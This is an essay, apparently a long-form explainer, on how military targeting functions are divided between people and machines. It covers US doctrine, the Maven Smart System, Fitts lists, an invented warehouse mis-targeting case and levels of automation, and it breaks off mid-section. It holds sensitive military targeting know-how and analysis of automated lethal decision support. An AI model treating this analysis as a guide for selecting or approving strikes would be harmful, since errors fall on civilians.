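# Dividing targeting tasks between people and machines: Fitts lists and joint cognitive systems

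## Targeting work and two ways of dividing it

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack and how. It starts from a commander's aims. Staff then collect images and signals, work out what they show, keep files on places and people, check the law and pick a weapon. After the strike, they assess what it did. Software does a growing share of this work, and a force that uses it has to decide which functions to give to people and which to machines. Engineers call this function allocation.

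Human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, has produced two traditions of advice on how to divide work between people and machines. One starts by comparing what people and machines do well, and the other starts from how their tasks depend on each other. The advice from either tradition on targeting would depend on the details of the work, and the American procedure is public.

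### The targeting cycle and its fast version

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the US doctrine on targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force might act against. A building therefore becomes a target because of what the enemy does in it. The doctrine divides the targeting cycle into six phases, which run from the commander's aims to the strike and the assessment of its effects.

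In the first step, the commander states what the operation is for, which kinds of target take priority and what the staff may do to them. Planners also decide how they will later judge whether the strikes worked.

Phase two, target development, includes most of the desk work. Analysts study how an enemy system works, such as an air defense network or a fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would hurt it most. Each candidate gets an electronic folder with imagery, coordinates, intelligence, planning notes and legal information. Intelligence agencies then "vet" some candidates by checking that they really have the function listed in the folder. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks the staff may well have mischaracterized, or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers, because checking every target would overload the agencies.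 Candidates must generally also go through validation, in which a board checks them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and against whom forces may fire.

Nomination, the formal proposal of a person, object or place as a target, happens at the start and end of this phase. Someone first proposes an entity for development, and weeks or years later a command proposes the developed target for a strike in a given period. The joint commander then approves one ranked list of targets. The staff must also keep a separate, current no-strike list of places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

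In phase three, planners work out which weapon, and how many, would do the damage they want. They also estimate collateral damage, the harm the strike would do to civilians and civilian property. The estimate includes a casualty figure, but the doctrine does not allow a strike to be decided on that figure alone. In phase four, the commander approves, amends or rejects the draft list, and orders go out. In phase five, units plan and carry out their missions, while checking that the target still matters and is at the location given in the folder. Phase six is an assessment of how much damage the weapon did, whether it worked as it should, how it affected civilians, and whether to strike again. The phases overlap considerably in practice, which the doctrine allows.

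All this describes deliberate targeting, which usually runs 24 to 96 hours ahead of the strike, according to Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the US Army War College. Some targets move, or turn up when nobody has planned for them. For these the doctrine has a fast version, dynamic targeting, with six steps of its own:

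- **Find.** A sensor picks something up, and the staff decide whether to pursue it, pass it to the slower process, keep looking, or drop it and perhaps add it to the no-strike list.
- **Fix.** More sensors turn to the object to confirm what it is and exactly where.
- **Track.** Someone or something keeps it in view. If they lose it, they go back to fixing it.
- **Target.** The staff validate the object against the law and the commander's guidance, clear the area of friendly forces, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval. This step can take long, because so many requirements meet in it.
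- **Engage.** The order goes out and the unit strikes.
- **Assess.** Analysts take a first look at the damage.

The same general standards of diligence apply to both versions, though a dynamic target may have less detail on file before the strike. A single aircraft with both a sensor and a weapon can carry out nearly the whole sequence alone.

The publication dates from 2018, but the procedure has outlasted several generations of software. The *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus*, which the Joint Targeting School in Virginia issued in August 2026, still includes the six phases and the six fast steps. The course lasts ten training days, with one hour of lectures on the law of war and one on estimating collateral damage, plus practical exercises.

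### Three legal tests

The law of war sets three requirements for any attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, including calling off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

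To count as a military objective, a building must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The Joint Chiefs of Staff call that last phrase essential and illustrate it with a school, store or museum, which becomes a military objective if enemy troops take up position inside and may well stop being one if they leave. Because a building's legal status can change in an afternoon, the folder on it can be out of date until somebody edits it.

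### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI-enabled software for this work is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google was an early partner and withdrew in 2018 after employee protests.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives the fullest public description of the software in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026). Computer-vision models go through satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a person checks the labels. The user can then select a boxed object and see which aircraft or other weapons are in reach, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The software can also propose and rank the options. The user orders the strike and watches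 its effects through sensor feeds in the same window. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that the same job used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

Large language models, added later, let analysts question the system in plain English and can search for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way, and the military used it through Maven in the Iran war. In early 2026, after a dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires suppliers to remove Claude from the products they use in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

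The gains in speed are large. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the software to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions without reducing analytical rigor. This is harder to accept, because the evidence CSIS gives consists of target counts, staff numbers and multiples of speed, and includes no error rates.

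The software had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS put the number at roughly 80,000 a year later, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's own statement that the user base doubles every six months. By March 2026, every combatant command (the regional and functional headquarters that run US operations) was using the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

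On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record, which means a permanent program with its own line in the defense budget. The details are in The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters story: the change was to take effect by the end of September, and oversight was to pass from the agency that handles satellite imagery to the Pentagon's AI office. The status has practical effects as well. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, whom the trade outlet interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, explained that the armed services had no formalized training for Maven users because they tend to start such work only once a system is a program of record. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons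 and commanders across one network.)

By then Maven was in use in the war with Iran. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 13,000 after a month. In an opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The two totals are similar, but Maven's share is less certain. Hudson credits the Reuters story, but the version published by The Business Standard mentions only "thousands" of strikes and gives no share. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies military technology, told O'Connor that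 the time operators have to review each package of intelligence is "exceedingly small". One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' school in the town of Minab.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. By that account, Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or ways to strike them, with a person approving the strike. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some armed drones come close to this. Loitering munitions circle until they find a target, and *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight.

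Debates about these weapons often describe human control in terms of a loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon fires only after that person authorizes it. With a person on the loop, it fires by itself unless the person vetoes the attack in time. With the person off the loop, there is no human involvement or oversight. Bode reserves the term "autonomous weapon" for this last group, but the definition above would also cover weapons with a veto, since they attack without further human action if the supervisor does nothing.

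A decision-support system remains decision support as long as a person must authorize the strike, however sophisticated the software is. It may only gather and display data, or it may predict what an enemy unit will do next or recommend a course of action. Whether a product counts as decision support can also change with how it is used. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the military began doing its targeting on Maven instead of using it to generate targets that people then review. American lawmakers have started to treat the software as something to regulate in its own right. Hudson's article describes a House committee's defense bill for 2027 that would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage.

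### Ten functions

The six phases are too coarse for dividing work between people and machines, because phase two alone includes imagery analysis, record-keeping and legal review. Sorting the work by kind gives about ten functions across the cycle and its fast version. Each function's inputs and outputs follow from the doctrine, and the last column combines the doctrine with what CSIS and Pentagon officials have described.

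| Function | Takes in | Hands on | Who or what does it in a force with Maven, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aims | National strategy and orders | Objectives, priorities, limits on attack | The commander and staff |
| Collect | Questions the staff need answered | Images, radar returns, intercepted signals, reports | Satellites, drones and other sensors, which people direct; Maven pools the feeds |
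| Detect | Sensor feeds | Marked objects | Computer-vision models; analysts confirm or correct the labels |
| Identify | A marked object and other intelligence about it | A named thing in a known place | Analysts working on Maven's combined map; models suggest the type |
| Keep target records | Identifications, reports, corrections | A folder for each place | Analysts write and revise; shared databases store and copy |
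| Nominate | Folders, new detections, the commander's priorities | A proposed target | Software suggests and ranks; staff put the proposal forward |
| Check legal status | The proposal, the no-strike list, the rules of engagement | A validated target or a rejection | A board or an authorized officer, with a military lawyer's advice |
| Estimate civilian harm | The target's position, the weapon, the people and buildings nearby | Expected casualties and damage | Trained and certified staff with computer models |
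| Choose the weapon and approve | A validated target, the harm estimate, the forces available | An order to strike or a refusal | Software ranks the options; the commander or a delegated officer decides |
| Assess the result | Strike reports and new imagery | Findings on damage and harm, advice on striking again | Analysts using the sensor feeds in Maven |

The order of the rows is approximate. An estimate of civilian harm, for example, depends on the choice of weapon, so planners go back and forth between that function and the next. Legal checks also recur, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack lasts until the weapon lands.

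Automation has advanced furthest in detection and in ranking targets and weapons. It seems to have advanced less in the legal check and the harm estimate, where the doctrine relies on boards, lawyers and certified specialists. None of the six basic capabilities Palantir lists for Maven is a tool for either task, although CSIS notes that the list is incomplete. Low demand may be part of the reason. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them.

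Record-keeping attracts less attention than detection, but almost every other function depends on it. In 2018 the national database of target intelligence was already being copied continuously between hundreds of sites, and assessment reports in the right format could update it automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a risk in such arrangements. For example, weather data can pass from machine to machine and reach a planner who doesn't know whether a forecaster has looked at it, so a decision about risk could rest on expired information. They recommended asking the relevant specialists whether the data are fit for use.

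### Two approaches to the division

The older approach takes a list of functions like the one above and assigns each to people or machines, depending on which does it better. Its usual tool is the Fitts list, a two-column list of what each side is good at. It is named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, whose team drew one up in 1951 for air traffic control. Engineers also call it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Bode finds the same reasoning in recent military thinking, notably in a 2018 concept note from the British defense ministry that would automate tasks according to "what humans are best and what machines are best at". Lowrance and colleagues apply the approach to dynamic targeting. They have software search for targets, pair targets with weapons and check for danger to friendly forces and civilians, and they reserve validation and authorization for people.

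The other approach treats people and machines as one unit that perceives, decides and acts, and judges that unit by what it achieves. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed this idea in the 1980s and called the unit a joint cognitive system. Designers in this tradition begin with interdependence, meaning how one party's work needs, changes or can help another's. For targeting, they would ask what an approving officer has to know about how the software produced a proposal, what the software should do when an analyst disagrees with a label, and how a doubt that comes up during the harm estimate gets back to the person who keeps the folder. The resulting design is for coordination, and people and machines may share several functions.

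### The grain warehouse

Both approaches can be applied to the same invented case. A warehouse stands at the edge of a river port. Nine years ago the national army stored artillery shells in it. A foreign analyst saw military trucks and a guarded gate in satellite images, opened a folder and recorded the site as an ammunition depot. A validation board correctly agreed, and the depot went onto a target list.

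Two years later the army moved the shells elsewhere and gave up the building. The owner rented it to a grain merchant, who now supplies the town's bakeries. The merchant kept the fence and the loading dock and hung a sign over the street door. Eleven people work there, and the lease is in the port's land registry. The roof and the yard look the same from above, and nobody has updated the folder.

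Then war breaks out between the two countries. The foreign commander wants to cut the enemy's supply of ammunition, so depots become a top priority. At harvest time, a satellite passes over the port, and a detection model marks six heavy trucks and some covered pallets at the dock, with a confidence score of 94 percent. The score measures only how closely the shapes in the image resemble the heavy trucks in the model's training data, not what the trucks carry. The software matches the position to the old folder, where traffic at the dock fits the entry "ammunition depot", and moves the site up its ranking. It proposes a strike and lists three aircraft within reach, the nearest 18 minutes away.

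A specialist estimates the civilian harm. The folder lists the building as a military store with no civilians inside, so the estimate covers only the houses across the lane and is low. The site is not on the no-strike list because nobody ever had a reason to add it.

The proposal goes to a targeting officer who has authority to approve it and has about forty others to review on the same shift. The screen shows the boxed trucks, the score, the words "ammunition depot", the harm estimate and the three aircraft. The date an analyst last reviewed the entry is in the folder, two clicks away. Legally, the building has been a civilian object for seven years, and anyone in the chain who learns of the grain before the weapon lands must stop the attack.

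## Assigning functions by comparing human and machine ability

### The 1951 list

The Fitts list began as advice on air traffic control. Around 1950, controllers at busy American airports kept aircraft apart by holding them in stacks, which occasionally delayed them for several hours. The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a better system, paid ten psychologists to work out what research on human operators it would need. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University led the group and edited its report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951).

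Most of the 84 pages deal with displays, radio speech and research methods. The list closes a chapter on which jobs in a future system should go to people and which to machines. It has eleven statements, six in favor of people and five in favor of machines:

| People did better than the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 did better than people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals, and exerting great force in a smooth, exact way |
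| Perceiving patterns in what they see or hear | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning, from many observations to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
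| Exercising judgment | |

Some of these statements rested on measurement, such as the finding that the eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. Experimenters also found that pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in flight took an average of 1.55 seconds to start leveling the aircraft once they could see their instruments. Fitts and his colleagues admitted that other statements were little better than informed opinion.

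They used "judgment" to mean applying remembered cases to a new one. An experienced controller can handle a new emergency by drawing on similar past ones, which no machine of the time could do.

The psychologists limited their comparison to "present-day machines", a phrase in both column headings, and wrote that nobody can foresee what engineers will build later. The first item in their research program was to find out how well people and machines perform each critical function, because planners had few rules for choosing between them. They also named several factors missing from the list that planners would have to weigh, including cost, training, maintenance and the loss of seldom-used skills. They doubted that people could monitor automatic equipment well, a warning that critics of the list later repeated.

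### From list to procedure

Designers turned the Fitts list into a procedure. They list a system's functions, identify the ability each one mainly needs, rate people and machines on that ability, and assign the function to whichever rates higher. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, cite a 1997 review in which the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique among practitioners.

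The next table applies the procedure to the ten targeting functions. One column uses the 1951 ratings, and the other uses ratings that a military staff might reasonably give in 2026. Several of the 2026 ratings are debatable.

| Function | Main ability it needs | Assigned on 1951 ratings | Assigned on 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aims | Judgment about what the operation is for | People | People |
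| Collect | Sensing faint or distant signals | People for light and sound, machines for other wavelengths | Machines |
| Detect | Perceiving patterns in many images | People | Machines |
| Identify | Perceiving patterns and recalling related facts | People | Machines for the type of object, people for its use |
| Keep target records | Storing facts for years and finding the right one | People | Machines |
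| Nominate | Ranking many candidates by fixed criteria | Machines | Machines |
| Check legal status | Judgment on cases unlike earlier ones | People | People |
| Estimate civilian harm | Computation | Machines | Machines |
| Choose the weapon and approve | Computation, then judgment | Machines choose, people approve | Machines choose, people approve |
| Assess the result | Comparing images from before and after | People | Machines |

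On the 2026 ratings, machines sense, search, store and calculate, while people set the aims, check the law and approve the strike. This matches the common formula "perception to machines, judgment to people". Fitts's group also assigned judgment to people, but it assigned them perception as well. Perception moves to machines when someone repeats the ratings with modern computer vision in mind.

Other industries divide tasks in much the same way. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us…?*, screened 8,729 sources for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and kept 123. Few of these named the Fitts list, but nearly all of those that discussed how to keep people involved left decisions to people, and the frameworks gave detection and identification to machines. This agreement among designers is weaker evidence than a measurement of how well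 people or machines decide. Dickerson and colleagues explain the agreement by saying that machines cannot yet develop judgment and expertise, but their chart of publications ends in the early 2020s, so most of the literature behind that view is older than the models now in use.

For the grain warehouse, the procedure produces the division of work that the foreign force already has, in which the model detects, the database stores, the software ranks and the officer decides. The model correctly detects six heavy trucks at the dock. The mistake is in the identification, which combines the question of what the object is with the question of what its owner uses it for. A designer who splits that function would leave the question of use with an analyst, while one who keeps it whole might give both questions to the machine because it detects trucks well. The result therefore depends on how finely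 the work is divided before any rating starts. De Winter and Dodou quote two critics, Peter Hancock and Stephen Scallen, who thought that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the terms of such a list.

### Versions for weapons

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has used this kind of comparison to argue against autonomous weapons. He accepts that computers can do some of the calculation. In 2012 he called choosing a munition that keeps collateral damage low the "easy proportionality problem", but denied that robots had the awareness or agency to decide on proportionality itself. Sharkey and Brehm (2014) added in *Losing control of our humanity* that even much better target recognition would not let a machine assess whether an attack is permissible.

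The abilities Sharkey lists for humans depend on deliberate reasoning. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) distinguishes this slow reasoning from the fast, automatic kind that people use to ride a bicycle. Only deliberate reasoning is suited to judging a target, but it needs time and attention, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. People then fall back on automatic reasoning, which leads them to suppress doubt, invent causes, favor whatever a computer suggests and ignore missing evidence. An observer reasoning this way may see people loading rakes onto a truck and conclude that they are loading rifles.

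In the warehouse case, everything on the targeting officer's screen is consistent with an ammunition depot, and the old review date is not visible. With so many other proposals waiting, the officer may lack the ability that the Fitts list attributes to people in general.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, sorts functions by the type of thinking they require. Her paper *Man versus machine or man + machine?* starts from an older scheme with three kinds of behavior. Skill-based behavior is practiced and nearly automatic, like holding an aircraft level. Rule-based behavior follows a known procedure, and knowledge-based behavior means reasoning from an understanding of the situation when no procedure fits. Cummings adds expertise and the uncertainty of the surroundings. In remarks that the National Academies published, she said that skills can be straightforward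 to automate if the sensors are good, and that automation gets harder as functions move from skills to rules, knowledge and then expertise, especially where uncertainty is high. In targeting, keeping a camera on a moving truck is a skill, and checking a position against the no-strike list follows a rule. Working out which depot's loss would most damage an enemy supply system takes knowledge, and interpreting conflicting signs about a warehouse takes expertise.

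The scheme improves on two fixed columns because the same function can go to a machine in one setting and to a person in another. Cummings used it this way in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She wrote that a Tomahawk missile is more accurate than a pilot against a fixed, well-mapped building, and that weapon delivery had rightly moved to the machine in such cases. She left the identification of moving or unexpected targets to people because machine vision was then too unreliable. She thought militaries would be obliged to use machines for this task too if they ever proved superior at it.

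One of Cummings's own examples shows a weakness in the scheme. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings says the mission should have had fairly low uncertainty because the target was fixed and known, but the maps were faulty and the review missed the error. The uncertainty was in the records, so checking whether the target moves would not have revealed it. The grain warehouse has the same problem. Cummings accepts that people make such mistakes when they choose targets, but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

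The comparison also underlies much current military talk about "humans with AI". As Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, describe the argument, people and machines each have valuable decision-making abilities that the other cannot replicate, so together they have more abilities than either alone and will perform better. The claim that each has unique abilities resembles a Fitts list, but it doesn't name the abilities. Hill and Gerras are skeptical that people are inherently better decision-makers. They doubt even more that the team will outperform its members, which is a separate question from whether a person or a machine performs a single function better.

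### Which human strengths remain

Anyone using the list in 2026 has to check the human column first, because several well-known assessments of machines are out of date. In 2012 Sharkey expected that machines might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Two years later Sharkey and Brehm wrote that military software could hardly tell a tank from a truck among trees. Cummings still called machine vision deeply flawed in 2019. Maven has since brought machine vision into use across the US military.

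In targeting, people have lost the advantage the Fitts list gave them in detecting faint signals. Radar and satellites sense what the eye cannot, and psychologists already knew in 1951 that instruments could respond to wavelengths outside human range. Machines have also mostly taken over perceiving patterns. They are clearly faster and can handle more data, but their accuracy is harder to judge from outside because the CSIS account of Maven includes no error rates. A careful staff would want those rates for each type of target, and for snow, smoke and camouflage, before taking people off the task.

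Long-term memory is now a machine strength too. The software in the warehouse case finds a nine-year-old folder at once. It lacks a fact that nobody entered, which a human analyst with the same folder would also lack. Inductive reasoning was the clearest human advantage in 1951, when no one had built a machine that could do it. Machine learning is induction from examples, as de Winter and Dodou noted in 2011, and language models now look for patterns across thousands of detections. Dickerson and colleagues write more generally that modern systems sometimes match or exceed people at tasks once considered uniquely human.

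People keep some of their advantage in improvisation. The psychologists argued that a machine would try only the solutions its designer had planned, but AI agents now make their own plans and write their own programs. People can still step outside the software, for example by asking someone who knows the port what is written on the sign over the street door. This advantage may come more from access than from talent, since a force could give the software a way to ask the same question. Human improvisation also has drawbacks. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to approve recommendations in bundles, or to change the settings so that the machine handles more cases alone.

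The last entry is judgment. Current models exercise judgment in many fields, in the 1951 sense of applying remembered cases to a new one, so the entry can no longer rest on machines being unable to do it. A narrower kind of judgment remains, which is deciding how much risk to civilians a military gain is worth. An ability test cannot rank people and machines on this because there is no set of correct answers to score them against.

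The ratings in the human column also depend on which human is being rated. Heller (2023), in an article on autonomous weapons, argues that their critics imagine a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and is immune to anger, a picture that decades of psychological research contradict. He expects machines to eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. Much of his case concerns people in danger, whereas a targeting officer at a desk is not under fire but can be just as rushed. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who gave each target 20 seconds and claimed to have added "zero" value. A fair comparison would rate both people and machines under the conditions in which they will work, because evidence that people do badly does not by itself show that a machine would do well.

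### The price of each kind of error

Calling a person or a machine "better" at a task is also too simple when the task allows two kinds of error. Someone who checks proposed targets can err by rejecting a military site or by approving a civilian one. De Winter and Dodou include expected-value analysis among the refinements of function allocation, and a small invented example shows how it works.

A force tests a machine and a person, each working alone, on 1,000 sites, 900 military and 100 civilian. The machine misses 5 percent of the military sites, and the person misses 15 percent. The machine wrongly passes 10 percent of the civilian sites as military, and the person wrongly passes 8 percent.

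| | Military sites missed | Civilian sites wrongly passed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Person | 135 | 8 | 143 |

By the total, the machine wins easily. But the total counts a missed depot and a bombed bakery as equally bad. Let *w* be the number of missed military sites that would be as bad as wrongly passing one civilian site. The machine's errors then cost 45 + 10*w*, and the person's cost 135 + 8*w*. The machine is the cheaper choice as long as

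45 + 10*w* < 135 + 8*w*, which means *w* < 45.

A commander who thinks that passing a civilian site is 10 times as bad as missing a military one should choose the machine, whose weighted errors total 145 against the person's 215. A second commander who thinks it is 100 times as bad should choose the person, whose total is 935 against the machine's 1,045. The two can agree on every test result and still assign the function differently, and they can't determine what *w* should be by further testing. The legal rules on distinction and precaution narrow the choice of *w* but don't set its value.

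The threshold of 45 is also less solid than it looks. In general it equals

(military sites × difference in miss rates) ÷ (civilian sites × difference in wrong-pass rates).

If the force moves to a town where half of the 1,000 sites are civilian, the threshold becomes (500 × 0.10) ÷ (500 × 0.02), or 5. A commander with a *w* of 10 should now prefer the person, even though neither the machine's ability nor the person's has changed. The right allocation can therefore differ between a desert base and a port.

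The gap in wrong passes is only two sites in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance. A tester would need about 3,200 civilian sites for each party to distinguish a rate of 8 percent from one of 10 percent by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power). Someone would also have to establish independently what each site was for.

Finally, the machine's error rates depend partly on its cutoff, the score a site must exceed for the software to pass it. A higher cutoff means more misses and fewer wrong passes. Suppose a higher cutoff gave the machine 12 percent misses and 7 percent wrong passes. It would then beat the person on both counts, and *w* would no longer affect the choice. A comparison at a single cutoff may therefore reject a machine that only needed adjusting. A commander can also tell a person to be stricter, but has less control over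 the result.

### The paradox of comparability

Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in 1963. To compare a person with a machine at some function, a designer has to describe the function in terms that apply to both. Jordan argued that people who are comparable to machines in this way are no longer needed, because a machine can replace them. James Reason restated the point in 1987. He said that a task someone can describe exactly should go to a machine and that only tasks that resist exact description are left for human flexibility, so on this view the list of tasks assigned to people can only shrink.

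Fitts had noticed this before either of them. In a 1962 article that de Winter and Dodou quote, he reasoned that anyone who understood how a person performs a function would have a model for building a machine that does it as well or better. He took the inability to build such a machine as a sign only of how much psychologists still did not know. In the same article he wrote that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list", an effort he called "trivial and somewhat misleading". Others continued the dispute. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done…?* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarizes a conference debate on the motion that nobody can ever divide the work on a rational basis, with closing comments from Alphonse Chapanis, one of the ten psychologists of 1951.

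De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox is fallacious, because the list includes human abilities that nobody can describe mechanically. Their example, the 1951 statement that no machine can reason inductively, is a poor one, because they mention one page later that machine learning lets computers do so.

Machine learning changes the paradox, though. Jordan and Reason assumed that an engineer needs an exact description of a task before a machine can do it. A modern model instead needs examples labelled with the right answers. There are plenty for detecting trucks, but for the legal check a force would need a large set of past cases on which lawyers agree. With such a set, it can compare officers with a model, but it can also train the model on those cases, so the officers' lead may not last. Without one, it cannot make the comparison, and the function stays with people because nobody has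 tested the alternative. In neither case has anyone shown that people will stay better at the function, although the usual formula suggests that someone has.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go further and claim that the comparison has always used the terms of technology and has therefore rarely favored people. The original list does not fit this claim well, since six of its eleven entries are on the human side. The list's later history fits better, because every new round of ratings has moved entries from the human column to the machine column. Hollnagel and Dekker also attribute to Fitts a complaint that engineers had perfected machines and hardly tried to improve the worker. The complaint comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook. Morris Viteles quoted it in his foreword to the 1951 report, then described the growing acceptance of the opposite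 principle, that machines should fit people.

Cummings and Heller would presumably welcome the shrinking list of tasks that people do better than machines, because fewer people will die by mistake if machines become better at identifying targets. The paradox is a problem only for someone who has a reason other than skill to keep people in a function, such as the need for a person to be accountable for the strike.

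### A theory of what gets automated

De Winter and Dodou defend the list in an unusual way, by treating it as a scientific theory. In their view it aims to explain or predict how designers divide work, and they test it against six criteria that researchers use to appraise models in cognitive science:

- **Plausibility.** The list assumes that performance is the main force behind automation, which is reasonable.
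- **Explanatory adequacy.** The eleven statements do not contradict each other, and they drew on the psychology of the time. Even Jordan granted that the facts in such lists were correct.
- **Interpretability.** Anyone can understand it.
- **Simplicity.** It has no equations and no interlocking parts, unlike many of its successors.
- **Descriptive adequacy.** It matches practice in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines mostly collect data and run routine controls while people diagnose and plan.
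- **Generalizability.** It covers physical and mental work and, "more arguably" in their words, it has held up over time.

This is a persuasive account of why the list survived. Rival methods often need elaborate calculations for one narrow application, while a designer can apply the list in an afternoon. The claim about time is weaker, because De Winter and Dodou concede that some of the eleven statements may no longer hold. If anyone may update the statements whenever machines improve, the lasting part is the rule that designers automate whatever machines do better, and the 1951 list is just one set of ratings for applying that rule.

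De Winter and Dodou first say that their defense of the list does not support using it to decide what machines should do, since they regard it as a theory and not as a guide to engineering decisions. On the next page, however, they write that if the machine surpasses the human, the function "must be automated". They also fault rival theories for lacking an explicit answer on whether to automate a function, though a purely descriptive theory would not need one. The six criteria do not justify such advice, because they test how well the list fits what designers have done, and designers may have chosen badly. Even if a theory perfectly predicted that armies will automate whatever makes strikes faster, that would not be a reason for them to do so.

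Targeting also gives some evidence that the list does not describe how functions are actually assigned. Estimating civilian harm is largely computation, which has been on the machine side of the list since 1951, so it should have been among the first functions automated. Yet automation seems to have gone further in detecting and ranking targets, perhaps because buyers automate what they want more of and, as Larry Lewis said, militaries rarely ask for tools to reduce civilian harm. The list is arguably more useful here as advice than as a prediction, because it identifies a job that suits machines and that armies have neglected. A staff would take that advice only if it had already decided that better harm estimates were worth paying for.

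## Choosing how much of each function to automate

A Fitts list assigns each function either to a person or to a machine, but many targeting functions already involve both. In a force that uses Maven, software ranks the weapons within reach and an officer picks one. Since the 1970s, researchers have described such arrangements by their degree of automation. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one reason to choose a middle degree is that operators who keep part of the work stay more aware of what is going on.

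### Ten levels and the loop

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They studied how a person can control an undersea vehicle's arms and sensors from a distance, and described ten ways to divide the job between the person and a computer. Later authors reworded the levels. The table paraphrases the version in common use and adds the military phrases about the loop.

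| Level | What the computer does | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
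| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

"In the loop" covers half the scale, from an officer who plans a strike by hand to one who clicks "approve" on a finished proposal. The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is less clear than it appears in the table, because a supervisor who can still abort a strike at level 7 is arguably on the loop.

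Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing. The targeting officer in the warehouse case is probably out of the loop in this sense, even though the military definition puts the officer in the loop because no aircraft attacks without approval.

### Four stages

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation, because a single number can't describe software that does nearly all of the looking but makes no decisions.

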